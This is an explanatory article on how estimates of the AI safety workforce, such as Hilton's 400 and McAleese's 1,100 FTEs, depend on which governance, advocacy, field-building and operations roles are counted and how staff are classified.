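# Counting governance, policy, advocacy, field-building and operations roles in the AI safety workforce

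## What is being counted and why the boundary matters

AI safety is research and practical work to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, including existential catastrophes, which would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Its best-known workers are machine-learning researchers, but the field also employs policy analysts, lobbyists, writers, foundation staff, event organisers and accountants. Estimates of the field's size differ partly because they count different groups of these workers.

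The same estimate can be cited for a field of about 300, 400 or 1,200 people, depending on which roles are counted. Hilton (2023) estimated in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* that around 400 people worldwide were working directly on reducing the chances of an AI-related existential catastrophe at the end of 2022. He made the estimate for 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers with social impact. About three quarters of the 400, or 300 people, did technical research. Hilton also put roughly 800 people in "complementary roles", 80,000 Hours' name for staff who support direct work without doing it themselves, which brings the total to about 1,200.

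The figure 300 can also refer to two different counts. Until December 2022, 80,000 Hours gave 300 as its total for all direct work, including governance and advocacy. Hilton raised that total to 400 and presented the change as a better estimate, not as growth. His newer estimate includes 300 technical researchers, but the match with the old total is a coincidence.

### The jobs in dispute

Every count of the AI safety workforce includes technical researchers. They run experiments on questions such as whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test, or work on the theory of how a very capable system might come to pursue the wrong goals. People disagree about which other roles to include.

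A policy researcher at a think tank might spend two months working out what an AI company should have to tell a regulator after an accident, then write a memo recommending a reporting rule. Policy researchers are a kind of governance researcher, a term that covers anyone who studies laws, institutions or company policies for AI. A lobbyist takes the memo to a legislator's office and tries to get the rule into a bill. A communicator explains the accident to the public in articles, videos or interviews. Lobbyists and communicators are both advocates because their job is to persuade officials or the public, while a governance researcher's job is to find something out. In a small organisation, the same person may well do both research and advocacy.

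*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published material on hiring in the field, treats all of this as one category, policy and governance. The category also includes people who handle compliance or write internal policies at AI companies, people who help interested parties cooperate, and people who do technical research for policy purposes. The technical researchers are hard to place. Someone who tests whether a regulator could verify what the chips in a data centre are doing needs technical training, but the work serves a policy. The word "research" doesn't settle where they belong because, according to the review, many posts about hiring needs leave it undefined. It usually seems to mean technical research, but in some cases it may include legal and policy research too.

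The boundary is also unclear for communicators. Hilton's 400 include people working on advocacy, while 80,000 Hours' 2022 profile of the problem lists journalism, along with operations management, as a complementary role. A writer at a campaign group would therefore presumably count among the 400 and a newspaper reporter who covers AI risk among the 800, even though they might do similar work.

Other jobs make this work possible. A grantmaker finds, assesses and oversees grants for a funder. She might read a proposal from a new research group, interview its founders, recommend a sum and check the results a year later. A training-programme manager runs a fellowship by advertising it, sorting the applications and pairing successful applicants with mentors. This is a form of field-building, which means recruiting, training, connecting and advising people who work or may work on AI safety. Career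 advisers are field-builders too. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also counts people who advise donors as field-builders, but puts foundation grantmakers in a separate category, even though both spend their time judging which projects deserve money.

Operations work keeps an organisation running. It covers finance, hiring, legal affairs, events and programme management, and the head of operations is responsible for all of it. According to the same review, operations and field-building overlap a great deal, and many field-building positions are operational in substance. A count that lists the two categories separately has to place the manager of a fellowship in one of them, and a careless count could include that person twice.

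The review also divides operations into "hard" work, such as finance or law, for which organisations can typically hire from outside the field, and "soft" work, such as programme or talent management, which usually requires some understanding of the field. An accountant at a safety institute may know little about AI and could do the same job at a hospital. Whether that accountant belongs to the AI safety workforce depends on what the count is supposed to measure.

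Research managers and directors of safety organisations fit badly into any of these categories. Research managers supervise technical researchers but, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, need not be great researchers themselves. The review discusses them under technical positions, though a stricter count could place them under management. The review's guess, made without statistics, is that a significant share of those who lead non-profits in the field are or used to be researchers. Such directors would count as technical staff if classified by training, but not if classified by their present duties.

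### Three boundaries

A technical-only count includes only people doing machine-learning or conceptual research on making AI systems safe. A direct-work count adds people working directly on AI governance, policy or advocacy, such as policy researchers, lobbyists and communicators. A whole-workforce count also includes operations, field-building, grantmaking and other support staff. Hilton estimates the three counts at 300, 400 and 1,200.

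Each of these counts includes the narrower ones, but the increases from one to the next are very uneven. For 2022, adding governance and advocacy to technical research raises the total by a third, and adding the complementary roles then triples it. The largest increase also has the weakest evidence, since Hilton said he was highly uncertain about the figure of 800.

It is easy to confuse the number of technical researchers with the size of the whole AI safety workforce, and 80,000 Hours does so in its career guide. The guide's *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* puts the number of people researching AI control and alignment at probably around 1,000. Both are technical subjects. Alignment means making AI systems act as their designers intend, and control means putting safeguards in place in case they do not. But the footnote cites a 2025 analysis that found about 600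 technical and 500 non-technical full-time workers. On that evidence, about 600 people do technical research, and the guide overstates the number by about two thirds. The footnote makes the error harder to notice because it describes all 1,100 as researchers.

A second page from the same organisation, 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, applies the 1,100 to everyone working on existential risks from AI, which suits a direct-work count better. It then says the figure may be an undercount and gives its own estimate of a few thousand people, without dividing them by role. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, gave a similarly broad answer when a reader of his newsletter asked whether anyone had analysed the numbers by type of risk. He was fairly confident that the people working on misalignment (AI systems acting against their designers' intentions) number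 in the thousands rather than the tens of thousands, and he added that more recent estimates commissioned by 80,000 Hours remained unpublished. These answers give an order of magnitude but don't show whether the totals include operations staff such as the accountant.

Hilton had to decide which harms to cover as well as which jobs to count. He left out AI ethics and safety work aimed at other risks, even where it might reduce existential risk indirectly. He also left out people who were still building up their skills. Someone could change either rule and keep the same role boundary, so two counts of direct work can differ even if lobbyists and communicators are handled the same way in both.

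### People and full-time equivalents

The total also depends on the unit, which can be people or full-time equivalents (FTEs). The headcount includes everyone who spends any working time on AI safety, while the FTE total adds up the share of a full working week that each person spends on it. A professor who spends a quarter of her time on AI safety adds 1 to the headcount and 0.25 to the FTE total. The headcount is therefore always at least as large as the FTE total, and could be much larger in a field with many part-time contributors.

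The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the international guide to collecting data on research and development, defines full-time equivalent (FTE) and headcount separately. It treats researchers, technicians and other supporting staff who contribute directly to research projects as separate categories of research personnel. A statistical office that follows the manual can report both a narrow and a wide figure from the same survey, with agreed names for both.

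Estimates of the size of the AI safety field are looser. Hilton gives 400 FTE in his summary, while the passage he reproduces from the 80,000 Hours profile gives around 400 people. These figures agree only if nearly everyone works on the problem full time. If academics with other duties make up much of the 400 FTE, more than 400 people must be involved, though his figures do not show how many more.

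Counting in FTEs also doesn't settle which roles to include. A head of operations who works full time at a safety institute and does no research is one FTE in a whole-workforce count and zero in a technical-only count, however accurately her hours are measured.

### Sorting by job or by employer

Even with the boundary and the unit fixed, counts can differ widely depending on whether a study classifies people by what each person does or labels each organisation and gives everyone who works there the same label.

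A hypothetical research institute has ten full-time employees: five technical researchers, one policy lead who briefs officials on the institute's findings, and four operations staff. A study that sorts by employer labels the institute "technical" because its main business is technical research.

| Type of count | Institute's contribution, sorted by job | Institute's contribution, sorted by employer |
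|---|---:|---:|
| Technical-only | 5 | 10 |
| Direct-work | 6 | 10 |
| Whole-workforce | 10 | 10 |

The whole-workforce figures agree because all ten people are counted whatever their label, but the technical-only figures differ by a factor of two. Sorting by employer counts the policy lead and the four operations staff as technical workers, so the results show no policy or operations workers at the institute. If the institute then hires two more people to run events, its technical total by this method rises from ten to twelve, even though it has no additional researchers.

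The error can also run the other way. If the same study had labelled the institute a policy organisation because its briefings attract more attention than its papers, it would have counted all ten employees as non-technical and left the five researchers out of the technical-only count. A single labelling decision can therefore move ten people, which matters in a field where the whole technical total may be a few hundred.

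Sorting by employer is practical because an outsider can often get an organisation's approximate size from its website, whereas finding out how each employee spends the week takes much longer and may require asking. The method works tolerably well when nearly all of an organisation's staff do the same kind of work, but badly for large employers with many purposes, such as universities and AI companies. No single label fits the entire staff of such an employer, and the counter has to estimate how many of them work on safety at all.

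Sorting by job also has hard cases inside such companies. Hilton included engineers who seemed to work directly on technical safety research, but left out machine-learning engineers who build systems mainly for other purposes, even if safety researchers might use them. Engineers in both groups may share a job title and an office, so a counter can't apply the rule from a staff list without knowing what each system is for.

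A study can combine the methods, for example by listing organisations and then guessing how many people at each one do technical work. This recovers some of the detail lost when staff are classified by employer. The quality of the guess depends on how well the counter knows the organisation, and a wrong guess makes the split between roles wrong even when the total number of staff is right.

### What people use the numbers for

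Writers on AI safety use headcounts to judge how neglected the field is. For example, 80,000 Hours compares its estimate of a few thousand people working on AI risks with the 3,000–4,000 employees of Nature Conservancy, a single environmental organisation. Writers also compare totals from different years to see whether the field, or some part of it, is growing. They also use headcounts to identify which kinds of worker are scarce relative to the work that organisations want done, but *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found no reliable 2026 estimate for this purpose that covered researchers, advocates, field-builders, operations staff and leaders together.

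## The estimates of 2022 and 2023

Before September 2022, most published figures for the size of the field were quick guesses about technical researchers. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022) collected several: about 50 people in 2020, fewer than 100 in 2021, and between 100 and 200 in 2022. Benjamin Todd had estimated 100 on Twitter by assuming about ten research groups of about ten researchers each. He later commented on McAleese's post that this number was off the top of his head and left out the last year of growth. By then he preferred 300 technical researchers, though he thought this was more likely too high than too low.

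### A list of organisations

Stephen McAleese replaced the guesses with an estimate based on a list of organisations that worked on AI safety, which he defined as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI. He estimated how many researchers each organisation had and added up the results. He relied most on web pages where organisations named their researchers. He also asked people who worked there and counted authors listed on safety publications, and he trusted LinkedIn's staff figures least. He counted in FTEs because he wanted to measure research capacity.

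His technical table lists 21 named groups. The largest is the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, with 25 researchers, and the smallest are start-ups with two. He estimated 20 each at DeepMind and OpenAI and 15 at Anthropic. The total is 277, with a range of 99 to 558.

"Other" is by far the largest row, with 80 people, more than a quarter of the technical total. An earlier version had a separate group for authors on the Alignment Forum, a site where researchers post their work. A commenter, Thomas Kwa, pointed out that four or five of that year's top authors already worked at organisations on the list. McAleese then looked up everyone who had posted in the previous six months or so and kept only those who worked at none of the listed organisations. They included independent researchers, master's and doctoral students, and participants in training programmes such as SERI MATS.

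The range runs from the sum of the lower bounds to the sum of the upper bounds. The true total would lie near either end only if McAleese had erred in the same direction for nearly every organisation. If his errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the range would overstate the uncertainty. But a definition of "safety researcher" that is too loose or too strict would affect every row in the same direction, and those errors wouldn't cancel.

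McAleese also estimated past growth, although he had no headcounts from earlier years. He assumed that each technical organisation had grown in a straight line from zero in its founding year to its size in 2022, then fitted an exponential curve to the totals. The curve rises by about 28% a year from 2000. His list included only organisations that still existed, so any that had closed are missing from the earlier years, which makes growth look faster than it was. The curve also gives about 200 researchers for 2022, well below his count of 277. He did not model the growth of non-technical researchers, so he had only a single count for them.

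### What "non-technical" meant

The non-technical table has 13 rows, which add up to 86 people, with a range from 41 to 203. McAleese described its contents as non-technical research, which covers governance, policy and "meta-level" work, meaning research about the field itself, such as his own headcount. This definition excludes most advocates and support staff, such as lobbyists, campaign video producers and fellowship managers, so the figure of 86 is not evidence that there were few of them.

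He did not apply the definition perfectly. He introduced "researcher" as a generic term for anyone working on AI safety, but all his examples were research jobs: research scientist, research engineer and research analyst. When he checked the website of AI Impacts, a small research group, he found two researchers and two support staff. He kept his estimate for the group at three, which matches neither the number of researchers nor the total staff. The table includes five people at Open Philanthropy, a foundation, presumably its researchers and not its grantmakers.

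McAleese rounded his totals to 300 technical and 100 non-technical researchers, or 400 altogether. The rounding added 14 people to the non-technical group, increasing it by about a sixth. He thought the true figures could be higher because he had probably missed some organisations. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) describes the same 100 as people doing non-technical AI safety "work", which could also include lobbyists and fellowship managers. The 2022 figure was a count of researchers, so it may not be comparable with later counts of non-technical workers.

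McAleese trusted the technical total more than the non-technical one because technical research is more clearly defined and because he had spent more time on it. Accordingly, he had low confidence in only one technical row, Anthropic, which accounts for 15 of the 277 people, but in three non-technical rows, OpenAI, DeepMind and "Other", which account for 30 of the 86. His bounds do not reflect this difference, since the upper end of each range is roughly five to six times the lower.

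### Mauricio's objections

The first version of the post put the number of non-technical researchers at 93. Within eight hours, a commenter called Mauricio argued that about 55 was more accurate. The table below shows the disputed rows and the later additions. The row for the remaining organisations is calculated by subtraction from the totals.

| Organisation | First version | Mauricio's view | Final version |
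|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | 10 | a few | 10 |
| Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) | 10 | 0 | deleted |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) | 5 | 0 | deleted |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | 10 | a few at most, with the row below | 4 |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | 5 | see above | 3 |
| Future of Life Institute | 5 | a few at most | 4 |
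| Epoch AI | 10 | about 3 | 4 |
| GoodAI | 10 | a few at most | moved to technical |
| Rethink Priorities | – | 8 | 8 |
| Open Philanthropy | – | 5 | 5 |
| OpenAI and DeepMind | 10 | not disputed | 20 |
| Three remaining organisations | 18 | not disputed | 18 |
| Researchers elsewhere | – | – | 10 |
| Total | 93 | about 55 | 86 |

Much of the disagreement was about who counts as a safety researcher. McAleese deleted SERI and BERI because neither seemed to have any full-time researchers. This followed his definition, but it oddly left out anyone at SERI who ran SERI MATS, even though the programme's participants could count as technical researchers in the "Other" row.

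The Future of Life Institute was harder to classify. Mauricio observed that it seemed to focus on policy and field-building, had no research section on its website and listed about two people as researchers. McAleese counted five people there who worked on AI policy and governance. He later lowered his estimate to four, about twice the number of researchers Mauricio had found. At least some of the four may have been advocates, so the count probably included a little advocacy after all.

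The estimate for CSET, a policy research centre in Washington, depended on whether research on AI policy counts as research on AI safety. Mauricio said that the centre didn't focus on safety and that he had it on good authority that well under ten of its researchers did. McAleese kept his figure of ten. He thought the centre had a core group of about five researchers with 20 to 30 others around them, and he had found more than 20 publications that year, though only about half seemed to be about AI governance.

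Mauricio could find no mention of policy or governance in GoodAI's research plan, and McAleese moved all ten of its people to the technical table. This reclassification lowered the non-technical total by ten and raised the technical total by ten, although nobody had changed jobs.

The changes to the rows that Mauricio disputed removed 40 people, but the total fell by only seven, from 93 to 86, because McAleese added 33 others over the same few days. Eight worked at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation whose governance team another commenter, Peter Wildeford, had pointed out. Five were at Open Philanthropy, and ten were researchers who didn't work at any listed organisation. McAleese estimated that last group from Google Scholar profiles tagged "AI governance", but Mauricio thought the number was closer to four. The last ten came from doubling the estimates for OpenAI and DeepMind from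 five to ten each, although McAleese thought each could be anything from 1 to 20. More than a third of the people in the final count were therefore missing from the original one.

### Hilton's rules

Hilton published his direct-work estimate of 400 FTE in January 2023, less than four months after McAleese's post. He excluded work on lesser risks from AI. He also excluded work on other problems that might affect existential risk from AI indirectly, such as improving how institutions make decisions, building up the effective altruism movement, or preventing war between great powers, which might rush to deploy AI if they fought. He included "other staff" at safety and governance organisations if they seemed to do the direct work themselves, whatever their job title.

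Hilton excluded people who were still building their skills, but this rule is hard to apply to a doctoral student who publishes alignment papers, since she is training and doing the work at the same time. McAleese had counted such students, along with participants in training programmes. Hilton used McAleese's figures with only minor changes to how they sorted organisations, and the combined total fell only from 363 to 348, so he probably didn't remove many trainees.

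### The sources behind the 400

Hilton's first source was AI Watch, a website that Issa Rice started in October 2017 to track people and organisations in AI safety. The site had no firm rules for inclusion. Rice generally looked for public work on the subject, but he also listed people in general jobs such as office management, though he was unsure whether this was ideal. He did not list funders, who were covered by a separate website about donations. Where he could not tell which employees of an AI company or a catastrophic-risk organisation worked on safety, he listed all of them. The raw database therefore includes office managers at safety institutes, and possibly some engineers who do not work on safety, but excludes the grantmakers who fund those institutes.

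Labels in the database do little to separate these people. According to Rice, 8,928 of the 9,061 positions recorded in June 2024 had no subject label, and only one was labelled "policy". About two thirds of the positions had no end date, which could mean that the person still worked there or that nobody had recorded the departure.

Hilton therefore had to use his own judgement. His earlier estimate of 300 came from AI Watch alone. In the 80,000 Hours profile *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (2022), he explained that he had guessed what proportion of each organisation's listed employees worked directly on existential risk from AI, and he gave a 90% interval of about 100 to 1,500 people. He warned that the database could omit some organisations, count people twice or include people who had left. A commenter on McAleese's post, jskatt, said it seemed to lack several organisations, including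 the Centre for the Governance of AI, which McAleese had credited with ten non-technical researchers. For the new estimate, Hilton went back to the database and compared the number of staff and researchers at each organisation.

The second source had a different purpose. In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), Gavin Leech argued that academics outside the field's usual organisations do a good deal of work that helps with AI safety. He estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI, then multiplied that number by the share of their work that might be relevant:

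relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

Here C is the share of AI research that makes systems more capable, and CS is the fraction of C that also helps make present systems safer. S is the share that deals directly with present-day safety, and SL is the fraction of present-day safety work that also helps with the long-term problem. If, for illustration, C is 90%, CS is 5%, S is 5% and SL is 10%, the relevant share is a little under 1%, or about 860 of 90,000 academics. Raising SL to 20% doubles the answer to about 1,700. Nobody had measured SL, and Leech warned that "the output means are not to be trusted".

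Leech's critics doubted that such people should count at all. One commenter said it would be odd to conclude that animal welfare isn't neglected just because a huge number of academics study animals. Leech agreed that AI safety remained highly neglected, and counted each unit of academic work as 20% of a unit of work aimed directly at the problem.

Leech counted non-research staff more narrowly than Rice did. His academic model covered only technical AI research, so it left out law professors who studied AI regulation. For the field's own organisations, he started with everyone in effective altruism and filtered them by interest in AI risk, direct work and time spent, which should have removed most support staff. Hilton divided Leech's organisations into technical and governance groups and adjusted the academic share to fit his own rules. He also added an estimate for academics outside computer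 science.

### Working the averages

Hilton's third source was McAleese's list. All three sources gave him a mean and a 90% interval for each kind of work, in FTEs:

| Source | Technical | Governance and strategy | Technical share of the two means |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI Watch | 196 (76–536) | 151 (51–359) | 56% |
| Leech, adapted | 580 (125–1,848) | 100 (48–268) | 85% |
| McAleese, adapted | 267 (110–552) | 81 (36–193) | 77% |

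Hilton combined them with a geometric mean, which for three numbers is the cube root of their product. This reduces the pull of a single very high figure, such as the 580 from Leech. He published only the rounded result, but his inputs are enough to repeat the calculation:

- Technical: ∛(196 × 580 × 267) ≈ 312
- Governance and strategy: ∛(151 × 100 × 81) ≈ 107

The sum is about 419, and technical work makes up 74.5% of it. These recalculated figures fit Hilton's published estimate of 400 and his statement that about three quarters of the people did technical research. An ordinary average of the same inputs would give about 458. Both totals are well inside his 90% interval of 200 to 1,000, so the choice of average matters much less than the quality of the data.

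The share of three quarters is uncertain because it averages sources that range from 56% to 85%. AI Watch gives the highest governance figure even though it apparently lacked a leading governance organisation, possibly because Rice listed whole staffs where the safety workers were hard to identify. That would have made governance organisations look larger. Leech's share is high, probably because his model includes many academic computer scientists.

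Leaving out only Leech lowers the total to about 339, while leaving out only McAleese raises it to about 460 and leaving out only AI Watch raises it to about 484. Most of the change is in the technical figure, which ranges from 229 to 394, while the governance figure stays between 90 and 123. The wider technical range comes mostly from Leech's academics, so it doesn't show that governance was measured better. Between the other two sources, the technical estimates differ by about a third and the governance estimates by nearly a factor of two, which fits McAleese's view that non-technical research is harder to define.

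McAleese and Hilton both estimated 300 technical workers and 100 others, for a total of 400. The two estimates aren't independent, since McAleese's list was one of Hilton's inputs. Hilton's estimate doesn't depend heavily on that list, however, because the other two sources alone give 337 technical and 123 governance workers.

McAleese also described his 100 as researchers, whereas Hilton described his as researchers and advocates. Hilton's method probably missed many advocates, since if both descriptions were accurate, there would be almost none. It produced one figure for technical work and one for governance and strategy, with no separate estimate for advocacy. McAleese's list was meant to exclude advocates, and Leech's model left out non-technical academics. Hilton's method may have counted some lobbyists and communicators through the staff lists in AI Watch, but it had no step for finding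 them.

The non-technical figure also barely changed when Hilton raised his estimate from 300 people to 400. About two thirds of the 300 did technical research, as did about three quarters of the 400, which leaves about 100 in governance and advocacy each time.

Hilton spent three or four hours on the first version and about two days on the second. He stopped there because he didn't expect more work to change anyone's decisions, since the field would be highly neglected with either 300 or 400 people. That was reasonable for an order-of-magnitude estimate, but comparing roles requires more precision. Adding 30 uncounted lobbyists would increase the total of 400 by less than a tenth, but the non-technical group by nearly a third.

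## The 2025 count, which sorts organisations rather than jobs

McAleese repeated his count in September 2025 and arrived at about 1,100 FTEs, with 600 in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical AI safety. The 80,000 Hours career guide takes its figures from this count. He had tried to count researchers in 2022, but this time he listed organisations and estimated how many people at each one worked on AI safety, whatever their job. This added campaigners to the total, but because he split the total by type of organisation, the two figures are a poor guide to how many people do each kind of work.

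### From a web search to a number

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* contains one table of technical organisations and one of non-technical ones. Each row gives an organisation's name, founding year, category and number of FTEs. McAleese doesn't explain in the post where the numbers come from. A commenter called Ben, who works at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, asked him to add an explanation, along with his rules for what counts as AI safety.

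McAleese explained in the comments that he found the organisations with Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, a Google tool in which a language model searches the web and writes up the results. Ryan Kidd of MATS, the training programme formerly called SERI MATS, also gave him data on organisations. McAleese then visited the organisations' websites himself, so the staff numbers are his estimates, not Gemini's.

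McAleese told readers of the LessWrong copy of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that he had looked at each organisation's team page, its LinkedIn page, what it had produced and who was associated with it, then made "an intuitive guess based on this information". The rounding is consistent with this, since 29 of the 45 figures in the non-technical table are multiples of five, when chance would produce about nine. In 2022 he had given a lower and an upper bound for every organisation, but the 2025 tables have only single figures, so a reader can't tell which of them he trusted.

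His rule for inclusion was loose. He included organisations that focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks) or contributed significantly to it, whether through research or work such as governance and advocacy. When a commenter asked whether he had counted only work on misalignment, he replied that the technical organisations also dealt with misuse, for example by researching jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety rules). Hilton, by contrast, had counted only work aimed at existential risk.

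### Versions of the total

McAleese has revised the count since publishing it. Apart Research, which organises research hackathons, had two rows in the original technical table, one with 10 FTEs and one with 40. A LessWrong commenter asked whether these rows separated the core team from hackathon volunteers. McAleese replied that the duplication was almost certainly a mistake, and the revised table has a single row of 30.

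| Figure | First version | Revised text | Sum of the revised table's rows |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Technical, including closed groups | 645 | 629 | 629 |
| Technical, active in 2025 | 620 | 604 | 604 |
| Non-technical | 489 | 500 | 489 |
| Total active in 2025 | 1,109 | 1,104 | 1,093 |

The 25 FTEs that separate 629 from 604 belonged to three groups that McAleese marks as closed in 2024: the Future of Humanity Institute, an alignment group at New York University, and the technical research of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The total printed under the revised technical table is still 645, left over from the first version. That total was already 4 too low, because the rows of the first table add up to 649, so the stated total fell by only 16 when the correction to Apart's rows removed 20.

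The revised text also gives 49 non-technical organisations with 500 FTEs, while the printed table still lists 45 with 489. McAleese had told commenters that he would add organisations and might lower at least one estimate, so the extra 11 FTEs may be the net result of several changes. All the versions round to 1,100, so the differences matter only for breaking down the total. The figures 604 and 489 are better for that because they match the printed rows.

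### What the non-technical labels cover

McAleese gave each non-technical organisation one of six labels:

| Label | Organisations | FTEs | Share of FTEs | Largest organisation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Governance | 16 | 223 | 46% | European AI Office (50) |
| Research | 17 | 161 | 33% | Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (25) |
| Advocacy | 9 | 79 | 16% | Pause AI (20) |
| Forecasting | 1 | 20 | 4% | Epoch AI (20) |
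| Whistleblower support | 1 | 5 | 1% | The AI Whistleblower Initiative (5) |
| Watchdog | 1 | 1 | under 1% | AI Lab Watch (1) |

The count has no label for operations, field-building or grantmaking. McAleese either included the person who runs payroll at the Centre for the Governance of AI among its 40 governance FTEs or left her out of the dataset, and the table doesn't show which.

The governance label covers employers that do quite different things. The European AI Office, which oversees the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models, has more than a tenth of all the non-technical FTEs. Its staff apply a law, so they are neither governance researchers nor advocates in the usual sense, although a direct-work count would include them. The UK AI Security Institute has another 25 governance FTEs and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation has 10. Together, the three government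 bodies account for 85 of the 223 governance FTEs.

Encode AI, with seven FTEs, is also labelled as governance. Yet in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Kidd names it among the groups that together defeated a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in the United States, which is advocacy by any ordinary definition. The advocacy figure of 79 therefore covers the staff of nine organisations that McAleese judged to be mainly advocacy groups, and the 223 counted under governance probably include some of the field's lobbyists.

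The count lists Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, with 15 FTEs under "research". *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, by a member of its staff, describes that person's team, which tries to increase the number of talented people working to prevent global catastrophes and has funded MATS, Constellation and 80,000 Hours, among others. This is grantmaking in support of field-building. The foundation has also employed well-known researchers, such as Joe Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra, so the 15 could be researchers only, or a mixture of researchers and grantmakers. The count therefore either leaves out the grantmakers or includes them under "research".

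The technical table includes one funder, ARIA, a British government agency that pays for ambitious research. It is listed with one FTE under "provably safe AI".

### Organisations in both tables

McAleese didn't force every employer into one table. Five organisations that were active in 2025 appear in both:

| Organisation | Technical FTEs | Non-technical FTEs |
|---|---:|---:|
| UK AI Security Institute | 50 | 25 |
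| Google DeepMind | 30 | 10 |
| OpenAI | 15 | 10 |
| Epoch AI | 5 | 20 |
| Center for AI Safety | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 105 | 70 |

These splits improve on a single label, especially for the AI Security Institute, which tests models and works on policy. But they cover only 175 of the 1,093 FTEs. The other 918, or 84%, are at organisations that McAleese placed wholly in one table or the other.

Some of the splits are also unclear. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, is categorised as "AI forecasting" in the technical table and "forecasting" in the non-technical one. Both labels describe the same activity, and the tables don't explain why five of its people are counted as technical and 20 as non-technical. McAleese may have been separating people who build statistical models from those who write reports, or he may have added Epoch to the two tables at different times without comparing the rows.

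MIRI is a clearer case. Its technical row ends in 2024 with 10 FTEs, and a non-technical row begins the same year with five FTEs under "advocacy". The institute dates from 2000 and didn't close; McAleese was recording its move from research to advocacy. A count by job would also record that move, but McAleese had to treat everyone there as having moved together.

### Moving five organisations

Five organisations in the technical table mainly train, host or support researchers: Apart Research (30 FTEs), MATS (20), the research centre Constellation (18), the London Initiative for AI Safety (LISA) and related programmes (10), and the fellowship provider PIBBSS (5). Together they have 83 FTEs.

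Kidd names all five as field-building organisations in *AI safety undervalues founders*. He has an interest in this, since he works for one of them and argues in the essay that the field gives its founders and field-builders too little status. He also warns that the essay is "a lot of hot takes". But his critics in the comments, who disputed many of his other points, didn't object to this classification.

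McAleese put four of the five (Apart, MATS, Constellation and LISA) under "misc technical AI safety research", and PIBBSS under "interdisciplinary". The miscellaneous category is the largest in the technical table, with 190 active FTEs. He describes it as mostly empirical research on subjects such as jailbreaks and scalable oversight (supervising AI systems on tasks that people find hard to check). Yet these four organisations account for 78 of the 190 FTEs, about two fifths.

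The staff profiles at MATS illustrate what such people do. According to MATS's *Jim Chapman*, its operations team builds and maintains the infrastructure that the programme needs to support its researchers. MATS also has a research team, but MATS's *Laura Vaughan*, the profile of the research director, describes that team's mission as speeding up other people's research by helping with ideas, research operations and collaboration. Its research managers help the programme's participants and their mentors do better research. One of Kidd's critics complained that almost nobody on the staff even attempts the kind of research that MATS teaches. His complaint is also a reason not to count the staff as technical researchers.

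Suppose, then, that all five organisations belong in the non-technical table:

| Sorting | Technical FTEs | Non-technical FTEs | Technical share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| McAleese's tables | 604 | 489 | 55% |
| After moving 83 FTEs | 521 | 572 | 48% |

Five labelling decisions are enough to move technical work from a clear majority to slightly less than half, making it the smaller of the two groups.

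This is only an illustration. It makes the upper-bound assumption that none of the 83 does technical research, but some do. MATS's *Chris Ackerman* describes a research manager who has also done independent AI safety research since early 2024. McAleese's figures may also include some programme participants, because he looked at both an organisation's team page and who was associated with its output. Participants at MATS or in an Apart hackathon are there to do research, so moving them would be a mistake.

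The non-technical group is larger only if at least 58 of the 83 people at these five organisations do no technical research. If all 30 people at Apart were researchers and nobody at the other four organisations was, the count would be nearly tied, at 551 technical and 542 non-technical FTEs. The available evidence on these organisations isn't enough to tell which group is larger.

The assumption gives an upper bound for these five organisations only. Support staff at the other technical organisations are still counted as technical. FAR.AI, listed in the table with 15 FTEs under its older name, the Fund for Alignment Research, runs an office space and events as well as doing research. METR, which tests what AI models can do, has 31 FTEs, and a few of them presumably handle hiring or accounts. If McAleese included such people, a count by job could put the technical total below 521.

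A direct-work count excludes field-builders, so on the same assumption it would leave out the 83, and the total would fall from 1,093 to 1,010.

The two tables don't cover the whole workforce either. Kidd lists nine notable field-building organisations, including the five in the technical table. The other four, BlueDot, ARENA, ERA and Pivotal, have no row in either table, though the row for LISA "and related programs" might cover some of their staff. The Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, which work on a wider range of problems, are also missing. McAleese seems to have included field-builders when their organisations also looked like sources of technical research, and to have left out most of the others.

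### Broad institutes and AI companies

People who work at the listed organisations raised some of the best objections. A commenter called Sean works at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, which is listed with 25 FTEs in the non-technical table. He pointed out that the centre covers a very broad range of topics in AI governance, ethics and the humanities. He said only "maybe a quarter" of this would be relevant to the governance of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society on the scale of the industrial revolution.

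A quarter of 25 is about six, close to the four people McAleese had settled on for the same centre in 2022 after a similar objection. Counting six people instead of 25 would lower the non-technical total from 489 to about 470. Sean expected the same problem at other broad institutes and named the Ada Lovelace Institute, which has 15 FTEs in the table. He gave no estimate for Ada, but applying the same fraction there would lower the total further, to about 459.

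McAleese accepted the point. He said he had guessed what fraction of each organisation's staff focused on AI safety, might have guessed too high in some cases, and could lower the figure for the Leverhulme Centre. He had therefore tried to adjust for staff who work on other subjects, but not for staff whose type of job differs from their employer's category.

Sean's comment contains an example of that second problem. Much of the relevant work at the Leverhulme Centre happens in the Kinds of Intelligence programme, which mainly evaluates AI systems and builds benchmarks, and uses the results to advise policymakers. Its researchers are technical, but they are listed in the non-technical table because of where they work. Moving them to the technical table would partly offset the transfer of MATS and the others.

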